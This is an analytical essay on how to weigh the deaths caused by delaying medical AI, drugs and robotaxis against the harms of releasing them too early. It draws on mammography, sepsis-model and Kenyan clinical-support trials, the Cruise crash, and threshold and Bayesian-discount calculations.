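A test score covers at most step 1. Google's mammography AI found 54 percent of cancers in old images from British screening services, while the first human reader found 44 percent, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. When 12 sites ran the system on new patients, the data differed enough from the old images that its threshold for marking a scan as suspicious had to be reset.

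Step 2 can fail even when the model is excellent. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what to do about it. Chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots identified one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than a control group using whatever source they liked, such as a search engine. Nature Asia (2026) reports that users often left out important details and that the chatbots sometimes misled them. Current chatbots are much better than the 2024 models in the study, but those models already had nearly perfect exam scores.

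Step 3 fails if the doctor has already started treatment, or if there is no specialist, drug or hospital bed. Step 4 fails if treating the illness earlier makes no difference.

A bad test score doesn't prove that an AI system has caused deaths either. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, had failed to recommend emergency care in 52 percent of the cases that doctors thought needed it, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). The test used 60 written cases, according to DHInsights. Nobody knows how many real users would have followed the advice, or what they would have done without it.

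### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for a medical AI system comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet in January, reports the full results of a Swedish trial. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each one.

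The researchers then followed the women for two years to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. ecancer and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* give the counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |
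| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups. So the trial is evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers, and that evidence doesn't depend on the judgement of a company that sells the AI.

However, the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the assignment was random, both groups probably had about the same number of cancers to find. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later under ordinary screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them was *overdiagnosis* and led to unnecessary treatment. If all 76 had been harmless and the number of interval cancers hadn't changed, the share found at screening would still have risen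 to 338 out of 431, or 78 percent.

There is good reason to doubt that overdiagnosis explains most of the increase. The improvement was in invasive cancers, which can spread, rather than in the very early cancers that raise the most concern about overdiagnosis. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also took the small, invasive tumours that AI found as a sign of real benefit.

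Interval cancers are better evidence about deaths because they tend to be aggressive. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that their rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to show that AI was at most 20 percent worse on this measure, and it narrowly did. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 percent, researchers would need about 1.2 million women. Deaths from breast cancer are even rarer, and the trial didn't compare them.

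The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. In Sweden, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers per woman. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares this with a 4 percent increase in a study where AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a 14 percent increase in a Korean study where AI helped a single radiologist.

The best evidence for faster adoption may be that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Radiologists are scarce, and a country that can't find two to read every mammogram could use AI to screen more women with the same staff. A rule that kept such a system out would probably lead to some deaths, though we can't tell how many from the trial. Many regions in Sweden have already started using AI.

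### The Epic sepsis model, before and after

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test.

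Researchers often grade sepsis prediction models by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

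Epic hadn't necessarily miscalculated. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis differently than they did, and had relied on billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so it could make accurate but useless predictions of sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat.

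Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same systems. This time the results supported Epic's own figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86. The 2021 result therefore doesn't apply to Epic's current product, although more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

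The new model still raises many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 60 percent excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model caught about 42 percent of all cases there.

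Wong and colleagues didn't set out to measure deaths, but a rough calculation shows how much of the benefit can disappear on the way. It combines their figures with an estimate from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that deaths rise by 4 percent for each hour that treatment is late:

| Step | Patients | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | 1,000 | |
| The model flags them in time | 600 | Measured |
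| Staff hadn't already noticed | 300 | Assumed |
| Staff act on the alert | 150 | Assumed |
| Would have died | 15 | About a tenth of sepsis patients died |
| Survive because treatment starts three hours sooner | About 2 | 4 percent per hour |

About 100 of the 1,000 patients would have died without the model. Under these assumptions it saves two of them, while someone who heard that it "catches 60 percent of sepsis" might expect it to save 60. Saving two is still worthwhile if staff can cope with the false alarms.

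### OpenAI's study in Kenya, and the trial that followed

Independent researchers have followed up a developer's study of Njeri's tool, AI Consult. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and warns clinicians about possible mistakes with a yellow or red alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (July 2025), compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Those with it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI featured these results in its announcement. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

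Independent doctors judged the errors from the clinicians' notes. Because the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those notes, it could improve the notes more than the care. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The follow-up was a randomised trial with no OpenAI authors, though three authors worked for Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had it. But treatment failed within two weeks for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the other. Failures included patients who still had symptoms or died.

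These counts are slightly worse for the AI, yet Michigan Public reports a 23 percent decrease in failures. The decrease appears only after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is reasonable because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. But even the adjusted result wasn't statistically significant. One of the researchers estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

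Experts rated 92 percent of a sample of GPT-4o's red-alert advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully only 20 percent of the time and partly another 57 percent. A newer model would give better advice, but that alone wouldn't make clinicians follow it.

Supporters of faster adoption can still make a strong argument from this trial. The best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda's clinics see over 1,000 patients a day, so if the best estimate is right, a year without the tool means about 1,800 more treatment failures. The tool costs four cents per patient, and the researchers found no sign that it caused serious harm. Waiting for a trial of 139,000 people could well be a mistake. But most of the additional treatment failures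 would be lingering symptoms, and only six people died during the trial, so it gives almost no information about whether the tool saves lives.

### When doctors get used to the help

People who expect a machine to catch mistakes tend to check less carefully, which researchers call *automation complacency*. They may also lose skill and then do worse when the machine is off or wrong.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this in four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The clinics began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021, but switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after:

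| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

If AI caused the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a trial can exaggerate the technology's benefit when the doctors working without it have grown used to its help. AI seems to help doctors find more adenomas if we compare only the last two rows. But even with AI, doctors did somewhat worse than in the first row, though that difference could be chance.

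But the study has serious weaknesses. Nobody randomly assigned clinics to use AI or go without, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many of the colonoscopies in the study as before, on a somewhat different mix of patients. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the study had no data on that. The clinics' detection numbers for advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most for cancer, didn't change.

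All 19 doctors were experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so if AI was responsible, reduced attention seems more likely than lost ability. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou also warns that differences between patients may explain part of the result. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI in colonoscopy because its effects on cancer and deaths are so uncertain.

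Working with AI can also improve people's own skills. In the OpenAI and Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts, which suggests that they learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. A developer can find out which effect its product has by testing the same people without the product, once before they start using it and again some months later.

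### When the alternative is no care

The case for speed is strongest where patients have nobody else to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. An AI system that is worse than a doctor could still save many lives there.

Suppose that 1,000 people have an illness that needs urgent treatment. With a doctor's advice, 900 of them would go to hospital in time, compared with 600 with a chatbot's advice and 300 with no advice. Replacing the doctor with the chatbot would mean that 300 fewer people get treated in time, but giving the chatbot to people who have no doctor would mean that 300 more do. The chatbot is equally accurate in both cases, so a regulator who compares it only with a doctor would reject it even though it helps people who don't have one.

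Most real services would have both kinds of user. In this example, the gains and losses cancel out if half the users would otherwise have seen a doctor. A developer who relies on the "no care" argument therefore needs to show who uses the product and what care they got before. A phone app may mostly attract people in cities who already have a clinic nearby.

People without a doctor may still have other sources of information. In the British experiment, people who used chatbots did no better than people who looked things up in their usual way. Researchers should repeat that comparison with current models in places where doctors are scarce.

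Poor care may be a bigger problem than lack of care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of people who die from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries had already reached the health system. For these patients, the right baseline is a clinic like Penda's, or a worse one. The Penda trial didn't test whether AI could bring care to people who have none, and Penda's regular audits may have left less room for improvement than elsewhere. AI also can't supply missing drugs or surgeons, and Njeri's patient benefited because there was a specialist to send him to.

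### What to ask of a developer

A developer who says that regulation of its AI is costing lives should be able to provide:

1. **The rule and the delay.** Which rule is stopping which customers from using the product, and since when? Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's first model without waiting for an outside test, so a claim that they had to wait would have been false.
2. **The version.** The evidence should come from the product that the rule is holding back, or the developer should explain why results from an older one still apply.
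3. **The baseline.** What would these users have otherwise: two radiologists, one, a search engine or nothing?
4. **Decisions by real users.** How often did people do something different because of the AI, and how often was the change right?
5. **Patient outcomes.** These should preferably come from a randomised trial, with the raw counts as well as the adjusted result. If the outcome is a surrogate, what shows that improving it reduces deaths?
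6. **Harm.** This includes false alarms, missed cases, and how well users perform when the AI is wrong or unavailable.
7. **Access for outsiders.** Can independent researchers test the product and publish what they find, and has the developer disclosed its unsuccessful studies?

Few developers will have direct evidence about deaths, because trials large enough to provide it are expensive. It would be unreasonable to keep every AI tool out of hospitals until someone has run such a trial. But a developer without that evidence should claim only what it has measured, such as more cancers found or fewer errors in notes. If it also estimates the number of lives saved, it should present the number as a forecast and show the assumption behind each step.

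## Adding the costs that each side leaves out

A forecast of lives saved usually counts only the deaths that a technology would directly prevent. People who fear delay object that this leaves out the drugs nobody develops, while those who fear premature trust object that it leaves out the damage a bad launch does to public confidence. Anyone can add to either list, so it helps to check whether the calculation already includes each item and whether the decision would change if the harm were as large as the evidence allows.

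The calculation already includes unseen victims, because B × s × f × d estimates their number. The fact that nobody can name them does not add to the total, but it may bias the officials who decide.

### Whom regulators have to fear

Critics of the FDA often argue that its officials have more to fear from a mistaken approval than from a mistaken refusal. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, makes this argument in *Drug Kingpin*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. *FDA's Bad Medicine*, from the free-market think tank CEI, goes further and states that people criticise the FDA for approving risky medicines but "never for keeping beneficial ones off the market". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that mistaken approvals tend to get corrected, while mistaken refusals can last for years.

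History partly supports this. Herder (2024) points out in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that drug tragedies such as thalidomide have created the political will for new laws. But protests by AIDS patients who wanted drugs sooner also helped bring about accelerated approval.

"Never" is certainly wrong today. In July 2025, after three deaths linked to Sarepta's gene therapies, Prasad and Makary asked the company to stop shipping its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Conservative commentators campaigned against Prasad, who left the FDA that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025). He returned two weeks later, but BMJ Group's *Vinay Prasad leaves FDA again amid dispute over Huntington's disease treatment* reports that he was to leave again in April 2026 after more disputes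 with drug companies. By then, Senator Ron Johnson, who chairs an investigations subcommittee, was looking into the agency's rejections of rare-disease drugs, according to Axios' *The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted* (2026).

Makary's resignation in May followed months of complaints from health industry executives, anti-abortion activists and vaping lobbyists (Perrone and Kim, 2026, *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief*). President Trump pushed Makary to approve flavoured vapes, but anti-abortion groups wanted tighter rules on the abortion pill mifepristone, according to Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026).

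Pressure to approve drugs isn't new either. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied the deadlines Congress set for drug reviews. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he explains that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start criticising the FDA once a deadline arrives. By his calculations, doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could at least quadruple the resulting error.

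These cases suggest that blame depends less on the type of mistake than on whether its victims know who they are. Parents of a boy with Duchenne know which drug they want, and the company's investors know what a refusal costs them. Most Americans who had heart attacks in the 1970s had never heard of timolol. If blame does work this way, fear of it makes regulators too cautious about drugs whose future patients can't identify themselves, and perhaps not cautious enough about drugs with an organised campaign behind them. A few cases from one administration aren't enough to measure this bias, which would require comparing the hearings and dismissals that followed approvals and refusals that did similar harm.

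Adding this bias to a death toll would count the same delay twice, because d already includes any delay the bias caused. Knowing about the bias is more useful for deciding how far to trust a regulator's judgement about a borderline product.

### The Cruise crash

A visible failure can also turn the public against a whole technology. Kalra warned that such a backlash might cause the most deaths of all. No robotaxi company had faced a serious backlash at the time, but Cruise did in October 2023.

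That August, California had allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge the public for driverless rides in San Francisco. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited the number of cars the company could run. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes a crash on the evening of 2 October. A woman was crossing a junction against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked too late, ran her over and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

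Koopman suspects that Cruise chose this response because people had complained about its cars blocking traffic. If he is right, an attempt to avoid blocking traffic made a serious accident worse.

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, but those who briefed state and federal regulators that day didn't mention it. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The firm found that staff had meant to let the "video speak for itself", and that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. It blamed an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors (GM), and that the report left out GM's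 internal discussions.

Prosecutors went further than Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* links GM's decision to the crash and the suspension. GM (2024) instead cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash was probably one of several causes.

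The Cruise case is weaker evidence for an industry-wide backlash than people often assume. Waymo kept operating in the same city and has grown a great deal since. Koopman also thinks the DMV arguably suspended Cruise more because officials felt deceived than because of the crash. An honest company might have been punished less severely.

The loss of one company also causes few extra deaths at first. If Cruise had grown to Waymo's present size and halved the death rate on its miles, it would now be preventing about 1.2 deaths a year. A halt to the whole industry would be far worse. If an early launch brings widespread use forward by one year but adds a 20 percent chance of a scandal that stops every company for five years, the expected delay is 0.2 × 5 = 1 year, which cancels the gain. Anyone who cites backlash as a reason to wait should therefore estimate how likely such a halt is and how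 long it would last.

San Francisco may be seeing a milder backlash now. Waymos stalled during the December power cut and again in heavy traffic on 4 July, and some residents have started to like them less, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. The mayor responded by backing a federal bill on how robotaxis should behave around emergency crews, which would require a 24-hour hotline and let authorities electronically bar the cars from an area. Waymo also supports the bill, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*. Rules like these may well make the cars safer without delaying their rollout much.

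### Lessons gained and lost by releasing early

Delay postpones what people can learn only from real use, such as a drug's rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74 percent chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 will have it.

Other lessons don't require a public launch. When Cruise's staff first analysed the crash, they called what happened an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car knocking a pedestrian into the next lane is quite foreseeable, so engineers could have simulated it beforehand. A company that counts learning as a benefit of early release should explain why simulation, a safety driver or a smaller fleet couldn't teach it the same things.

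Early release can also make it impossible to learn whether a product works. Patients who can buy a drug have little reason to risk getting a placebo, and their doctors may refuse to enrol them, as some did with CAST. If those refusals had stopped the trial, doctors would have kept prescribing encainide and flecainide. At CAST's death rates, the drugs would have caused about 4,800 extra deaths within ten months for every 100,000 similar patients who took them.

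This cost is largest when only a randomised trial could reveal the harm. It is smaller for robotaxis, because human drivers will share the streets with them for years and researchers can keep comparing the two as long as companies publish their mileage.

### Discouraged investment and protected products

Strict regulators may lead companies to abandon products before testing them. A biotech stock fund fell more than 5 percent when Vinay Prasad became the FDA's vaccine chief in May 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Prasad To Depart FDA Following Tumultuous Term as CBER Chief*. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Vaccine Chief Vinay Prasad Set to Leave Post Next Month* (2026) reports that biotech shares rose on news that he was leaving.

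But share prices depend on expected profits, and a company can profit from an approved drug that does nothing. Investors would also sell if a regulator got better at spotting useless drugs. A count of abandoned projects would be better evidence. About 12 percent of drugs that enter trials win approval, so if a stricter rule led companies to drop 50 drugs at that stage, patients would lose about six approved drugs. They would lose fewer if companies dropped the least promising ones first.

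Lax approval can also discourage investment, because proving that a product works brings little advantage if rivals can sell theirs without proof. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* describes a possible example, the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee passed 12 to 11 in February. Under the act, manufacturers would write their own argument that their cars are safe, and neither NHTSA nor anyone else would have to review it before the cars went into service. A companion bill would raise each company's limit on cars exempted from federal standards from 2,500 to 90,000 a year.

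Waymo and Tesla both support the SELF DRIVE Act, which would let them certify themselves in the same way, even though only Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. The Reason article still favors the bill over its main rival, arguing that Congress's weak federal standard would be easier to improve than 34 different state laws. That may be true, but under the bill, evidence about one company's cars would help open the market to every company's cars. This problem is much smaller when each product has to qualify on its own evidence.

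### More driving and stalled cars

Crash rates per mile say nothing about how many miles people travel. Suppose that people in some region drive 10 billion miles a year and 100 of them die. Driverless cars then replace every human driver and cut the death rate by 20 percent, from 1 to 0.8 per 100 million miles. But the rides are so convenient that total driving rises by 30 percent, to 13 billion miles. The number of deaths becomes

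13 billion × (0.8 / 100 million) = 104.

Each mile is safer, but four more people die. Zipper uses the same percentages to make this point about crashes. In general, if a technology cuts the death rate by a fraction r, total deaths rise once driving grows by more than r / (1 − r):

| Cut in the death rate per mile | Growth in driving that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 percent |
| 20 percent | 25 percent |
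| 50 percent | 100 percent |
| 80 percent | 400 percent |

Extra driving is therefore a serious objection to releasing cars that are barely safer than human drivers, as RAND's most permissive policy would, but a much weaker objection to Waymo's record on injuries. If the true reduction is between 55 and 82 percent, driving would have to more than double to cancel it.

Driverless taxis are certain to add some driving, because they travel empty between passengers. At Waymo's rate of empty driving in California, a five-mile ride may involve almost ten miles on the road. If the ride replaces a trip in the passenger's own car, the extra miles would cancel nearly all of a 50 percent cut in deaths per mile, though ordinary taxis drive around empty too. Passengers who switch from trains and buses reduce the safety benefit further, because public transport is much safer than any car. But some of the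 extra trips will be valuable, especially to people who can't drive because of age or disability.

Crash figures also miss the harm a robotaxi can do by stopping in the wrong place. Fire crews and paramedics in San Francisco have complained for years about robotaxis blocking their way. Human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths a year over the distance Waymo covers. If Waymo's cars prevent half of those, one or two deaths a year from late ambulances would cancel the gain. But Waymo's figures also imply that its cars prevent roughly 620 injury-causing crashes a year, and it would take hundreds of harmful delays to cancel that benefit.

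Outsiders need a count of such delays to judge this. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, asked Congress to make companies report whenever a car blocks a lane for more than 60 seconds after a safety stop. Kevin Mullin, the congressman behind the emergency-crew bill, introduced another bill last year that would require companies to publish data on unexpected stops and blocked emergency crews.

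### Other ways to save the same lives

Critics of driverless cars often reply that cheaper measures would save more people sooner. Zipper suggests smaller SUVs, narrower lanes, traffic cameras and devices that keep drivers to the speed limit. He points out that Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death.

Bailey and Erickson favour the "Safe System" approach, which means designing roads so that drivers' mistakes seldom kill anyone. Minnesota adopted it, and its road deaths fell by 40 percent in ten years. The same fall nationwide would prevent about 15,700 deaths a year. The earlier estimate for widespread driverless cars, which are probably decades away, was also about 15,700 deaths prevented a year.

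But the evidence for safer roads deserves the same scrutiny as Waymo's. Cars were also getting safer during those years, so road design can't explain all of Minnesota's improvement. Bailey and Erickson also cite a 100 percent fall in the rate of fatal crashes at Maryland junctions that got roundabouts. Highway agencies tend to build roundabouts where there have been unusually many crashes, and some of those junctions would have had fewer crashes the next year even without roundabouts.

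The comparison is fair when two measures compete for the same money, street space or legislative time. It is also a fair reply to anyone who presents driverless cars as the only way to prevent road deaths. It becomes an evasion when a city could easily do both. Banning Waymo doesn't get a roundabout built, and if the cars do save lives, people will die because of the ban, even if the city could have saved others for less money.

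Zipper accepts that the measures can go together, but worries that politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular changes. A critic could support this by naming a project that a city postponed for that reason. Supporters of the cars who argue that every month of delay kills people should be just as impatient for speed cameras, or explain why they aren't.

When a city both makes its roads safer and adopts driverless cars, the combined benefit is smaller than the sum of the two separate benefits. If safer roads had already cut deaths by 40 percent, the same driverless cars would prevent about 9,400 deaths a year instead of 15,700.

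### People who never agreed to the risk

A patient considering an unproven drug can ask about the risks and refuse it. The woman the Cruise car dragged was not a customer and had never agreed to help test its software. Pedestrians can't avoid test cars without staying off the streets, just as nobody could opt out of an extinction risk from advanced AI.

Supporters reply that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, including drunk ones. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every pedestrian must consent, since that rule would prohibit human drivers too. And if a robotaxi is less likely to hit people than the driver it replaces, keeping it off the road leaves pedestrians with a larger risk that they didn't agree to.

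But the reply depends on the safety claim being true. Without good evidence, a pedestrian faces an unknown change in risk for the sake of somebody else's ride. Risk can also shift from one group to another even when total deaths fall. Suppose a fleet prevents ten deaths among people in cars but causes three more among pedestrians. Seven fewer people die, but pedestrians are worse off and have much more reason to object than if everyone's risk had fallen.

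Companies should therefore report results separately for people outside the car. If Waymo's figures for crashes with cyclists are right, cyclists benefit from its cars, even though nobody asked for their consent. But that benefit is not a reason to expose them to another company's cars.

Individual consent is impossible on a public street, so communities have to decide through their governments. They accept human drivers on conditions such as licences, insurance and liability for harm. Koopman proposed that Congress give computer drivers the same duty of care. In California, state agencies decide about robotaxis, so San Francisco's officials could complain about Cruise but not stop it. The state agencies could stop it, but for about ten days after the crash Cruise left the DMV to make that decision without telling it about the dragging.

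## Weighing the two possible mistakes

Regulators usually have to approve or refuse a product before anyone knows whether it works. How sure they should be before approving it depends on how many people would die from a mistaken approval and how many from a mistaken refusal.

### The threshold probability

Suppose a product would save B lives a year if it works and cost H lives a year if it doesn't. (B now stands for benefit, not for baseline deaths as in the earlier formula.) H covers deaths from side effects or crashes, as well as deaths among people who would otherwise have used something better. If p is the probability that the product works, permitting it saves pB lives a year on average and costs (1 − p)H. Permitting therefore beats refusing when

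pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*, which is how likely a benefit must be for permitting now to have a better expected result than refusing. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes the version that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised for them, and *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may be caused by streptococcus. The doctor should prescribe an antibiotic if the infection is likely enough that the expected benefit outweighs the harm.

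Consider two drugs that would each save 1,000 lives a year if they work. The first is for a fatal disease with no other treatment, and would cost 50 lives a year if it doesn't work. The second is a preventive drug for millions of fairly healthy people, and would cost 3,000:

| | H = 50 | H = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold probability | 4.8% | 75% |
| Result of permitting if p is 30% | 265 lives saved a year | 1,800 lives lost a year |
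| Result of permitting if p is 80% | 790 lives saved a year | 200 lives saved a year |

If each drug has a 30 percent chance of working, a regulator should permit the first and refuse the second. That is roughly the share of cancer drugs with accelerated approval that were later shown to extend survival. Calling a benefit "unproven" is therefore not, by itself, a reason to refuse a drug. Saying "it will probably work" is not enough to justify approval either, since even a 70 percent chance would be too low for the second drug.

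Only the ratio of H to B affects the threshold, so nobody needs to know either number exactly. But each number has to cover the whole period its mistake would last. If a regulator would withdraw a harmful drug after one year but take three years to reverse a mistaken refusal, the second drug could kill 3,000 people in total or save 3,000, and its threshold falls from 75 to 50 percent. This difference in timing favours early approval only if somebody is collecting the evidence that would expose a harmful product.

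The formula also treats the decision as final, but a regulator can often wait for more information or permit a product on a small scale. A seller who overstates a product's effect gains in two ways under the formula, because the exaggeration raises B, which lowers the threshold, and also makes p look higher.

### Discounting a reported effect

A study's result combines the true effect with luck, and good luck tends to contribute more to impressive results than to unimpressive ones. One way to correct for this is to start with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each size of effect seemed before the study. A *sceptical prior* treats large effects as unlikely.

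In the blog post *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sceptical prior. One is centred on a harmful effect, so a product has to overcome a presumption that it makes things worse. The other is centred on no effect, which suits a world where most effects are small. Gelman recommends the second as the default for clinical trials.

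If the prior is centred on zero and both it and the study's error follow a bell curve, the discount is simple:

discounted effect = reported effect × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the study's standard error, a measure of how far luck could have moved the result, and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. When the two are equal, the fraction is one half. A reported 40 percent reduction in deaths becomes 20 percent. (Statisticians usually apply the discount to the logarithm of the risk ratio, which would give 23 percent.)

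Suppose s and τ are both 15 percentage points. The prior then implies that about 95 percent of such products change the death rate by less than 30 points in either direction. After the discount, the product still has a 97 percent chance of some benefit, but the chance that it cuts deaths by at least 30 percent drops to 17 percent, from 75 percent if we take the study at face value. A critic can thus accept that a product helps and still reasonably reject the seller's estimate of lives saved.

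The discount should be smaller for a larger study. With four times as many patients, s would fall to 7.5 points and the discounted reduction would be 32 percent. The prior should come from the record of similar products, and setting it equal to the study's uncertainty is only a convenient starting point. If the prior is already based on that record, lowering the result again because similar products often fail would count the same doubt twice.

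### Why a larger sample does not remove bias

The discount so far corrects only for chance. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and a robotaxi fleet has 80, but the company's count misses a quarter of those 80. The company reports 60 crashes, so a true reduction of 20 percent looks like 40 percent. Over ten times the distance, it would report 600 crashes against 1,000 expected. The apparent reduction would still be 40 percent, but the margin of error would be much narrower, making the wrong figure look more certain.

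Selective reporting can also mean publishing the best of several studies. If a company runs five studies of a useless product, each with a standard error of 15 points, the best one will show a reduction of about 17 percent on average. Larger studies shrink this kind of bias because their results vary less by chance. They don't help if the company picks a flattering baseline or leaves out harmful events in every study.

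A separate allowance for bias has two parts. The first is to subtract the amount by which such reports are usually too favourable. The second is to add the uncertainty about that amount to the study's own. Suppose that independent checks of similar claims have lowered the reported effect by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The reported 40 percent then becomes

(40 − 10) × 15² / (15² + 15² + 10²) ≈ 12 percent.

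If the study were so large that chance played no part, the same calculation would give 21 percent. Without the allowance for bias, it would give the full 40 percent.

The right allowance varies between sellers and between versions of a product. Outside tests contradicted Epic's figures for its first sepsis model but supported those for its second, and the Insurance Institute's recount nearly matched the reduction in injuries that Waymo reported. An allowance of 10 points is therefore only an example, and a seller can earn a smaller allowance by letting outsiders check its results.

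### Montazerhodjat and Lo's analysis of drug trials

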